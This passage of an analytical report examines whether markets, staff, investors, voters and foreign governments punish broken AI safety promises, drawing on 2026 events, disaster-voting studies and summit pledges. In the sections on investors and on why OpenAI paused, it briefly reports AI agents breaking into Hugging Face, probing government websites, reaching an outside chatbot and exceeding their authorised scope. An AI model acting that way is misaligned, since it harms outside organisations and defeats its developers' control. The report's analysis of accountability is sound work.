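Revenue figures show no sign that customers punished Anthropic for this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for 10 times a year. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's annualised revenue also grew. Reports put it above $40 billion in mid-August, a month after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Axios,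 citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September.

This timing is weak evidence about whether customers care. A company that would have doubled its revenue from 100 to 200, but lost a tenth of its customers over a broken promise, would still grow to 180. Its managers might notice the missing 20, but headline readers would see 80% growth. New models also came out in the same months, and demand for AI was rising everywhere. Many customers had probably never heard of the pause pledge, and those who knew about it had few stricter suppliers to choose from, since Anthropic's main competitors had weakened their own commitments to pause.

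A better test would compare customers who learned about the change with similar customers who didn't. Researchers could survey business buyers about whether they knew of it, then check whose contracts lapsed. Even then, buyers who follow AI policy may differ from others in ways that affect whether they renew.

Companies also have easier ways to respond to a boycott than changing their conduct. Brayden King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found in *Keeping Up Appearances* that companies facing a boycott publicised more of their good works. A company accused of breaking one safety promise might similarly make several new ones. A Scholars Strategy Network summary (2013) that draws on their research concludes that private campaigns may work best when they supplement government enforcement, and that activists who ignore government may weaken it.

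### Employees

Employees have had the clearest recent success. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, and had paid half of it. In June 2026 the fund helped defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. OpenAI's staff objected strongly, and Brockman backed down. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), which relays that report in Arabic, adds that staff warned of damage to the company's reputation and of talented people leaving for Anthropic.

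Around the start of October, Brockman told staff he had no plans to pay the second $25 million. The fund had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later, another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not give again either.

The staff had several advantages. They knew exactly what Brockman had done, they could complain to him directly, and a rival with a more cautious reputation was an obvious alternative employer. Their request was also easy to grant, because dropping the second payment didn't reduce OpenAI's revenue or delay a model. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) notes that Brockman and his wife had already given the first $25 million, and by then Bores had lost.

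The donation didn't break a safety commitment, so the episode is only indirect evidence that employees would punish a breach. Many employees own shares in their company, and keeping a promise that delays an important model may reduce the value of those shares. An engineer who objects to her company president's politics doesn't face that conflict of interest. It would be stronger evidence if staff forced a company to run a test it had promised, even though the delay let a competitor launch first.

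Resigning is the strongest action an individual can take. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up that money is a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, which makes the warning easier to believe. But one resignation deprives the company of only one person's work, and it removes a critic who might have argued from inside for the promised tests.

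Staff who want to stay can sign an open letter, such as the one of July 2026 on pacing AI development. A letter solves part of the coordination problem, since each person can see who else has signed and feels less exposed. But the signatories keep working, so the letter's force depends on whether managers read it as a warning that people will leave. When Amodei and Altman backed a slowdown two months later, they may have been listening to their staff, but the summer's break-ins had also given them other reasons to do so.

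### Investors

Barnett and King could measure investors' reactions because the companies they studied had share prices. OpenAI was still raising money privately in September 2026, and a private company's valuation changes only when it raises money. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026. Its agents then attacked Hugging Face, and the company interrupted its training more than once and shelved a major release. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

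Investors may not have agreed to the valuation OpenAI sought, and nobody knows what it would have sought without the attack that summer. Still, a rise of nearly two-thirds makes it hard to believe that fear of how investors would react had given OpenAI a strong reason to be careful. Some investors may even have seen the attack as proof of how capable its models were.

Google and Meta have daily share prices, but these also reflect advertising and many other businesses, so a skipped safety test would barely move them. Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public could make it easier to study how investors react to broken safety promises. Researchers could compare its share price in the days after a breach was revealed with the price they would have expected otherwise, as Barnett and King did after chemical accidents. Researchers would need many such events, including at other companies,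 and would have to exclude days when the company announced other important news.

Researchers should also look at what happens when a company keeps an expensive promise. If its shares fell because it delayed a model to finish testing, investors would be punishing it for being careful, and managers paid in shares would have less reason to keep such promises.

### Business and government partners

After Bhopal, insurers were among the quickest to punish chemical companies. Barnett and King quote a broker who complained in 1985 that underwriters had become reluctant to cover anything associated with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has its own reason to care about safety, and it can refuse cover without organising a campaign. But because the underwriters treated every company alike, each had little reason to be more careful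 than the others.

A bank or hospital that buys AI services can hold its supplier to safety promises more effectively if its contract lets it see test results and leave if the supplier skips a test. The supplier then risks losing that contract, and the customer can enforce the terms without the public's help. Such a customer has a better combination of knowledge and power than any other audience, but it may also depend on the supplier. If a hospital has built its records system around one company's model, leaving could take months and put patients at risk.

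Governments are unusually powerful customers, and they don't always want AI companies to show more restraint. In a dispute in early 2026, the Defense Department moved to cut Anthropic off because the company refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. This punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions, so other companies bidding for military contracts could conclude that similar restrictions would put those contracts at risk.

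### Why did OpenAI pause?

OpenAI repeatedly interrupted work on its most advanced models in the summer and autumn of 2026, though public pressure may not have been the reason. In August it announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

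A wider pause followed in September. OpenAI stopped the training run in which an agent had reached an outside chatbot. By the 25th it had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

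Several explanations fit these events, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What points to it | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | The Hugging Face attack had been in the news for weeks | Internal messages about customers, recruits or headlines; work that resumes once attention fades |
| Technical failure | Agents escaped their limits, and a model failed internal tests | A decision to stop that came before any publicity; work that resumes only after a fix passes a test |
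| Legal exposure | Other organisations had been harmed, and officials were asking questions | Lawyers setting the terms of the pause; a pause limited to activities that create liability |
| Government pressure | OpenAI's agents had probed government websites | Requests from officials that predate the pause |
| Sincere concern | Altman had agreed that the industry should slow down | A costly stop over a danger that no outsider knew about |

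Technical failure is the simplest explanation for the September stop. A company whose agents keep escaping has a reason to stop training them even without outside scrutiny, because it can't rely on its own product. The shelved release also fits this explanation. The public learned of it from a newspaper, and a company trying to placate its critics would more likely have announced it, although companies sometimes leak news that makes them look responsible.

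But a technical fault in one training run doesn't explain why OpenAI also stopped so much other work. The Associated Press reported that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed government websites. The pause therefore looks like a response to publicity or to the government, but the timing could be the same if engineers had realised that the fault affected every model and the company had announced both pieces of news together.

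After Anthropic's models breached three organisations during security tests, the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Similar failures led to similar pauses at two companies with different managers, which modestly supports the technical explanation. Public pressure may still have contributed, because both companies' failures had become public by the time they described what they had paused.

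The order of events inside OpenAI would be the best evidence of whether managers paused because they feared the public reaction. That explanation is much stronger if they paused only when a reporter called than if they decided to pause before they knew that the incident would become public, though even then they may have expected a leak. OpenAI could publish the dates on which it discovered each problem, decided to pause and learned that outsiders knew, and an evaluator with access to internal messages could check them.

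Even if public pressure caused the pauses, it took effect only after the agents had broken into another company's systems. A pause in September can't show that managers feared the public's reaction in June, before the attack. If the reaction to the Hugging Face attack made managers more afraid of the next incident, we would expect them to take more precautions before anything goes wrong, such as testing a model for longer even when it has behaved well so far.

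## Whether voters punish governments over AI safety

Voters can remove a government that breaks a promise about AI safety. Political scientists call it retrospective voting when people vote based on how a government has performed. To enforce a promise this way, voters must know that the government made it, notice that it hasn't kept it and blame the right people. They must also care enough to change their vote, even though they are also voting on issues such as taxes, hospitals and wars.

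Each requirement reduces the number of voters who might punish the government. Suppose one voter in ten knows that the governing party promised to regulate AI. Half of them think it has broken the promise, and half of those voted for the party last time and so have a vote to withdraw. If 4% of these disappointed supporters switch because of AI, the party loses 0.1% of the total vote (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.001). These figures are invented, but a promise can be popular and still have almost no effect on an election.

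Voters in Britain can assign blame fairly easily, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants. In the United States, a president can blame Congress for not passing a law. Members of Congress can blame the president's veto, or the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to advance.

To punish a government over AI, voters also need an alternative they think would handle it better. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports a March 2026 NBC News poll that asked which American party was better at handling AI. The Republicans were chosen by 20% and the Democrats by 19%, while 33% said neither was doing a good job and 24% said they were about the same. Someone who is angry with the government about AI but expects no better from the opposition has no reason to switch on that issue. But Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*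 reports an April poll in which nearly everyone picked a party. The Democrats led by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Researchers can use floods, storms and fires to test whether voters reward governments for preventing harm. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election results, federal spending and disaster damage for American counties across the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national changes that affected every county in a given year.

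They divided the spending into relief and preparedness. Relief came after a disaster and was mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending came before a disaster and included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

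Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, the party gained one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Healy and Malhotra found no detectable gain in votes from preparedness spending. Their estimate of its effect was slightly negative, and they could reject the hypothesis that voters rewarded the two kinds of spending equally.

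Healy and Malhotra also estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1% over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so they added the later savings, assuming that the defences lose 6% of their value a year and that the money could have earned 4% interest elsewhere. This raised the total to about $15 per dollar. That figure is an average, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Even so, preparedness was a very good investment that voters gave presidents no reason to make.

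It is less clear why voters ignore spending on preparedness. They ignored large projects as well as small ones, and they ignored projects that began and ended within a single presidential term. This suggests the reason isn't just that a president who pays for a levee has left office by the time it holds back a flood. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and not when it paid for collective work such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending almost never goes directly to individuals, so this may be part of the answer. Healy and Malhotra had no data on media coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had never heard about the projects.

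Like a levee, a law that makes AI developers test their models gives everyone a little protection, pays nobody, and has no visible result when it works. A government shouldn't count on winning votes by passing such a law, and if it abandons the law, it may lose none until something goes wrong. After a disaster, ministers might even gain votes by compensating the victims.

They can't be sure of it, though. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the president's party still lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the early coverage of the botched rescue better than the money that followed.

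Public demand for prevention can also fade quickly, as it did after Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, which exaggerates the fall, but most of it is probably real. If public concern about the AI break-ins of summer 2026 fades at a similar rate, few people may still be asking for a law after a two-year delay.

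### Do voters dislike prevention, or just not hear about it?

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters seem interested only in disaster relief, not prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election results can't show what voters want if voters don't know what the government did. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put preventing disasters ahead of relief, and 20% would put relief first. Even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, a clear majority favored prevention.

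These preferences were also fairly stable. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had considered only the arguments for it and 0.72 among those who had considered the arguments for relief first. Respondents also preferred hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention.

Both studies can be right, because survey respondents learn from the survey what a governor spent, whereas real voters seldom find out. Gilens and colleagues also cite research which found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise a new levee, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward it, which seems to confirm the politician's belief.

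Publicity may help governments win votes for disaster preparedness. In the late 1990s, an American programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities preparedness grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in the counties with these communities than elsewhere, relative to their earlier results. Healy and Malhotra treat this result as only suggestive, since they couldn't rule out that other differences between the counties explained it.

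If the main problem is that voters don't know about preventive measures, that is good news for AI safety, because telling voters about a law is easier than making them value prevention. But someone has to explain the law in terms they understand, and a testing requirement is less visible than a levee.

The disaster study may not apply to AI for two other reasons. Taxpayers pay for levees, while developers would bear most of the cost of safety rules, and some voters may like the rules for that reason alone. Prevention can also be popular when people see it. Healy and Malhotra give the example of airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and think the government may have spent too much on it. An AI law passed after a famous attack might also win votes, though it might do more to prevent a repeat of that attack than to prevent a different one.

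Most importantly, the study measures whether voters reward prevention, not whether they punish broken promises. Governments may never have promised those counties a levee. A written pledge gives the opposition something to quote, which could lead voters to punish neglect more than they did in the disaster data.

### A British pledge and an American order

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto pledge of binding rules for the most powerful AI models is a good test case because Labour won a large majority and couldn't blame a hostile parliament if it failed to deliver. The new government was already more cautious in that July's King's Speech, which set out its legislative plans and said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

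According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, a draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024, but none appeared. There was then talk of a consultation in late autumn 2025, but that hadn't appeared by the following spring either. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained 37 bills (LabourList, *King's Speech*, 2026), none of them devoted to AI. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found that AI featured only in minor ways, for example in a bill that would let businesses test new products in real settings under controlled conditions.

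Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. In October his government proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. If Parliament passes it, Labour could claim to have delivered part of its pledge without an AI bill. But the government apparently has no plan to go further soon. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek agreement with other countries before introducing a dedicated law at home. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks to address.

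The delay has not visibly hurt the government in elections. Labour changed its leader in 2026, but LabourList was already describing a growing rift within the government in May, and nothing suggests that the missing AI bill played a part. The people complaining about the delay are mostly politicians who follow AI. Members of the House of Lords have expressed frustration, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq, that bill was unlikely to get far without government support.

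However, voters haven't yet had a chance to punish Labour at a general election. The next one is due by August 2029, and a law passed in 2028 would still fulfil the undated pledge. Having no bill after five years would be much better evidence of a broken promise than having none after two and a half. Even then, to show that voters had punished Labour for it, researchers would have to find people who voted Labour in 2024, knew about the pledge and changed their vote because Labour hadn't kept it.

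An election ended an AI safety policy in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required, among other things, that developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

This promise to remove a safety rule was much easier to check than Labour's, because it named a document and one person could fulfil it with a single signature. Elections can therefore help get promises against regulation carried out, as well as promises to regulate.

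Trump presumably wanted to revoke the order anyway, and few people can have voted for him because he promised to, so fear of the voters probably did not make him keep his word. The election mattered mainly because it gave power to someone who opposed the policy. If a safety rule rests only on an executive order, it can disappear this way even when most voters like it, because they may care more about other issues.

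### The midterm elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted for a new House of Representatives, 35 senators and many state governors. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins* reported at least 54 Senate seats and 228 House seats for them, with a few races still uncalled.

Two rival networks of super PACs have spent heavily on elections, hoping to influence AI policy. (A super PAC is a fund that may spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.) Public First, which Anthropic helps fund, wants stricter regulation. Leading the Future, which Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen helped fund, wants light federal rules.

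| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 17 | 48 |
| How many of them won | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

These figures come from NDTV Profit, which published them while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Other counts of the money differ. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

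Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that voters preferred light regulation. For example, a fund that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 40% chance should expect about 41 winners even if its money made no difference.

Competitive races are more informative. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve with a result by the morning after the election, and the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI funds had lost nine. But this is better evidence about cryptocurrency than about AI, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million that the funds spent on losing campaigns was cryptocurrency money in a single Senate race in Ohio.

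The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary that Alex Bores, who had helped to write an AI law, lost in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. His defeat doesn't show that voters opposed safety rules. As Stan notes, the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and the side that spent more lost. The result may still have frightened other legislators who want to regulate AI.

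Leading the Future's allies did worse in South Carolina, where they spent $4.8 million to help the Republican senator Darline Graham keep her seat. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." The result was a shock because Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

Part of the swing was clearly due to the national mood. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gives Graham 46.5% of the vote, so Andrews beat her by at most 7 points, and the swing since 2024 was at most 25 points. On election night, News India Times' *Takeaways from a Republican wipeout* put the national swing at 15 points or more. A 15-point swing would only have cut Trump's lead from 18 points to 3. Anger about data centres might account for some of the remaining swing of up to 10 points, but so might the candidates or Republicans who stayed at home.

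In Kansas, by comparison, AI groups spent only $81,000 on the Senate race, White reports, yet the state elected a Democratic senator for the first time since 1932. Democrats evidently didn't need a fight over AI money to win in Republican states.

The results were much clearer when people voted directly on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict them. Stan, using a different count, reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

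### How much did AI matter to voters?

NBC found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good. This measures their opinion of AI but not its salience, which is how much the issue influenced their votes. Voters who strongly dislike AI can still vote entirely on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important issue. *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, lists the six choices that NBC's exit poll offered: the economy (39%), the state of democracy (33%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%). AI wasn't on the list, so people who cared about it most had to pick another issue, and the poll couldn't count them.

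CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) comes closer to an answer. In its exit poll, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote. But voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and roughly nine in ten said the same about the cost of living and about government corruption. At least four in ten voters must therefore have named both data centres and the cost of living, and the poll doesn't show which of the two they would have given up.

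The CBS poll also found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Someone who dislikes data centres can vote against one in a local ballot measure without giving up anything else, but voting against a party over data centres means accepting the other party's policies on everything. Gilens and colleagues found that ballot measures to fund disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures, which is compatible with this explanation. After Katrina, for instance, 64% of Californian voters approved a bond for flood defences, although many lived far from the levees it would repair.

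People's specific fears about AI also affect how to interpret the result. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a national poll from October in which 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, though that is still a large share for such an alarming belief.

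People often oppose data centres for reasons that have little to do with what AI models can do. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a March poll in which 65% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. A politician could satisfy many of these people by moving the data centre to another county, without requiring anyone to test a model.

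### What were voters punishing?

Three people on the winning side explained the result differently, and each had an interest in their own explanation. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The head of the Guardrails Alliance, another fund that supports regulation, stressed the revolt against data centres (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said "we won on affordability" (quoted in Bangladesh Chronicle, *US midterm results*).

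The main evidence for a mandate on AI safety is that candidates who campaigned for it won, but Democrats won nearly everywhere that year, including places where nobody had said much about AI. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election, proposed a ban on superintelligence and won a Senate seat. Candidates who had written AI laws in Colorado and California won seats in the House.

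Public First's campaign also makes it harder to tell whether voters gave a mandate for AI safety. Curi (2026) notes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the group's advertisements, like those of Leading the Future, largely avoided the subject of AI. A voter who chose a Public First candidate because of an advertisement may not have known that the advertisement had anything to do with AI.

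Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans lost whether Public First or Leading the Future had backed them. If AI safety had decided many races, the Republicans backed by Public First would probably have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. Party seems to have mattered far more than a candidate's position on AI. This is evidence against a mandate, but it doesn't prove that voters were indifferent, because few of them knew which fund had supported whom.

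The national swing towards Democrats can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. The Guardrails Alliance, which did make AI an issue, spent more than $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. But he had survived several close contests before, and many other things could have decided a single race.

The national swing probably explains most of the result. Trump's approval rating was 37% in the NBC exit poll, and a separate survey reported in News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio* found that voters' top issues were the economy, health care and the war with Iran. Data centres may well have added to the swing in some states, because successful candidates in Ohio and Texas made them central to their campaigns and the local ballot measures confirm that voters were angry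 about them. There is much less evidence that people voted for rules on testing advanced models.

Researchers could learn more by comparing Democrats who campaigned on AI with similar Democrats who didn't. If the first group improved on their party's 2024 result by 18 points and the second by 15, campaigning on AI might have added 3 points. The researchers would have to check that the first group hadn't chosen the subject because a local data centre had already turned people against the incumbent.

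None of these explanations involves a broken promise. The Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so. If some of their candidates lost votes because people wanted stricter rules, they lost them over an unpopular policy that the party had promised. Nobody had missed a deadline under the White House Accord, because it didn't have any yet.

In Britain, by contrast, the government hasn't fulfilled its pledge, but there has been no general election since it was made. There is some evidence that voters punish unpopular AI policies. Surveys about war also show that people disapprove of leaders who go back on their word, but no election has yet shown voters punishing a government for breaking an AI safety promise.

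Fear of being unpopular can still change what governments do. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden quoted by NDTV Profit, expects members of Congress to worry more about voters than about the industry's money. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor. Donalds nevertheless endorsed state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose. He may have done so with voters in mind, or because he believes in the rules.

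This kind of pressure pushes politicians towards whatever the public currently wants, not necessarily towards keeping their promises. In 2026, the public's demands included lower electricity bills and fewer data centres. A government could respond to both while quietly dropping a plan to test models for dangerous abilities. A promise is most useful when public attention has moved elsewhere, but by then few voters are likely to remember it.

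The winners have already made new promises. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman whom Public First supported, said she would demand "federal transparency, accountability, and technical standards" for AI. She didn't set a date, and her party holds fewer than the 60 Senate votes that most laws need and faces a president who can veto them. If no law has passed by the 2028 election, she can still say that she demanded one. Her voters may not be very surprised, since 63% of voters in a January poll reported in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) already lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

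## Promises that governments make to one another

If a government breaks a promise about AI that it made to another government, its own voters may disapprove and the other government may stop cooperating. Of all AI promises, these most resemble Fearon's crisis game, in which leaders address a foreign rival while their own citizens listen. But leaders in that game threaten war, whereas governments at AI summits have mostly promised one another reports and meetings and declared good intentions.

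### Four summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Participants also agreed to support a scientific report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on what researchers know about the risks.

In Seoul the following May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they intended to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, in an international network. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. They aimed to have proposals ready to discuss before the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

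About sixty countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration of February 2025 on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, and the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and neglected national security.

More than eighty countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States joined them. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. This did not contradict the declaration, because everything in it was voluntary.

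| Promise | What outsiders can check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: support a scientific report on AI risks | Whether it appeared | Kept. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026 |
| Seoul: link the safety institutes in a network | Whether it exists and meets | Kept. Members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 |
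| Seoul: develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the French summit | Whether anyone published any | Lapsed. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds |
| New Delhi: advance "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | Almost nothing | Too vague to judge |

The two kept promises were cheap. Publishing a report and holding meetings don't oblige anyone to delay a model or pass a law, so governments would probably have done both without any fear of punishment. (The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, but it never promised to keep the word.)

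Shared thresholds would have demanded more, because a government that agrees a model is too dangerous to release will face questions if a company in its own country releases such a model. Ministers could argue that they had only expressed an ambition to develop proposals, but the date still passed, and it is hard to find a minister who suffered for it. Every signatory had let the same promise lapse, so none was well placed to criticise the others.

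### Would voters mind?

Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, tested whether people punish a president for breaking an international agreement, using trade rather than war as the example. In the experiment, as described in Chaudoin's 2012 working paper, American respondents recruited through Mechanical Turk read about a fictional company that made metal brackets and was losing business to a cheaper European producer. Everyone read that import restrictions would protect the company's workers, and that the president imposed them. Some also read one of three randomly assigned arguments against the restrictions: that they violated trade agreements, that they would cost jobs at construction companies, or that they would have unspecified "adverse consequences".

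Among people who read no counterargument, 68.8% approved of the president. Among those who learned of the broken agreement, 58.0% did, about 11 points lower. Neither of the other arguments had a statistically significant effect. Chaudoin then divided respondents by their views on trade.

| View of free trade | Approved, no counterargument | Approved, told of the broken agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
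| In favour | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 points |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 points |
| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 points |

Chaudoin concludes that a broken agreement matters mainly to people without firm views on the policy. Free traders already disliked the trade restrictions, and protectionists liked them too much to care that they were illegal. This is plausible, but the groups were small, with only about 80 "no opinion" respondents in each experimental condition. Support for the president fell 8.8 points more among those respondents than among free traders, but the margin of error is about 18 points, so the groups may not differ. A follow-up experiment had a similar result, with similar uncertainty. Learning of the broken agreement lowered support by about 10 points among ordinary respondents, but by only about 2 among people whom Chaudoin had first primed to worry about losing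 jobs to trade.

Most people have no firm views on how governments should test AI models, so on Chaudoin's account they could punish a broken promise. But they may also accept the government's reason for breaking it. Among respondents with no opinion on trade, even the empty argument about "adverse consequences" lowered approval by 7.6 points, an effect statistically indistinguishable from that of the broken agreement. Voters with firm views, for instance that their country must build advanced AI before China does, may not care about the promise at all.

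Climate pledges are more like summit promises on AI than trade agreements are, because governments choose their own targets and face no legal penalty for missing them. Such pledges can still affect public opinion. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) reports that Americans were much more supportive of emissions controls in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris climate agreement.

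Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, studied what happens when other countries criticise a government that falls short. In their main experiment, 2,884 Americans read that the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25%. Each then read that the country had passed no new laws, had passed laws that cut emissions by 5%, or had kept the pledge in full. Half the respondents also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

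| What the government did | Approved, no foreign criticism | Approved, with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism from other countries, the government gained most of the available approval by keeping a fifth of its promise. Approval was only 9 points higher when it made the full 25% cut than when it made a 5% cut. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, approval was about 30 points higher for full compliance than for partial compliance. Criticism made little difference when the government had done nothing, presumably because most people already disapproved.

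The source of the criticism made little difference. In another experiment, with 2,878 people, criticism lowered approval of the 5% cut by 13 to 19 points, whether it came from allies, other countries or both. The government's reply mattered more. The 22-point penalty shrank to 8 when the government apologised and said it would do more, but only to 16 when it told foreigners to stop meddling. Tingley and Tomz doubt that the public would accept apologies indefinitely.

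A government that promises to test advanced models but sets up a small institute that examines only a few of them is in much the same position as one that cuts emissions by 5%. It may get most of the credit, and foreign criticism could take much of that away. But respondents in the climate experiment read that experts agreed on the size of the cut, whereas a foreign critic of AI testing would have to find out how much the government had done and persuade voters that it wasn't enough. The experiment also measured approval of a policy among people who had just read about the criticism. Tingley and Tomz expect smaller effects on approval of a politician, and many voters would never hear the criticism.

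### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began a formal dialogue on AI in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place during trade talks in the United States. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced another round of talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

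The American and Chinese announcements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, differ slightly. The United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American commitment. The American text also refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Both announcements are vaguer about the incident channel. They set no deadline for it and don't define an incident.

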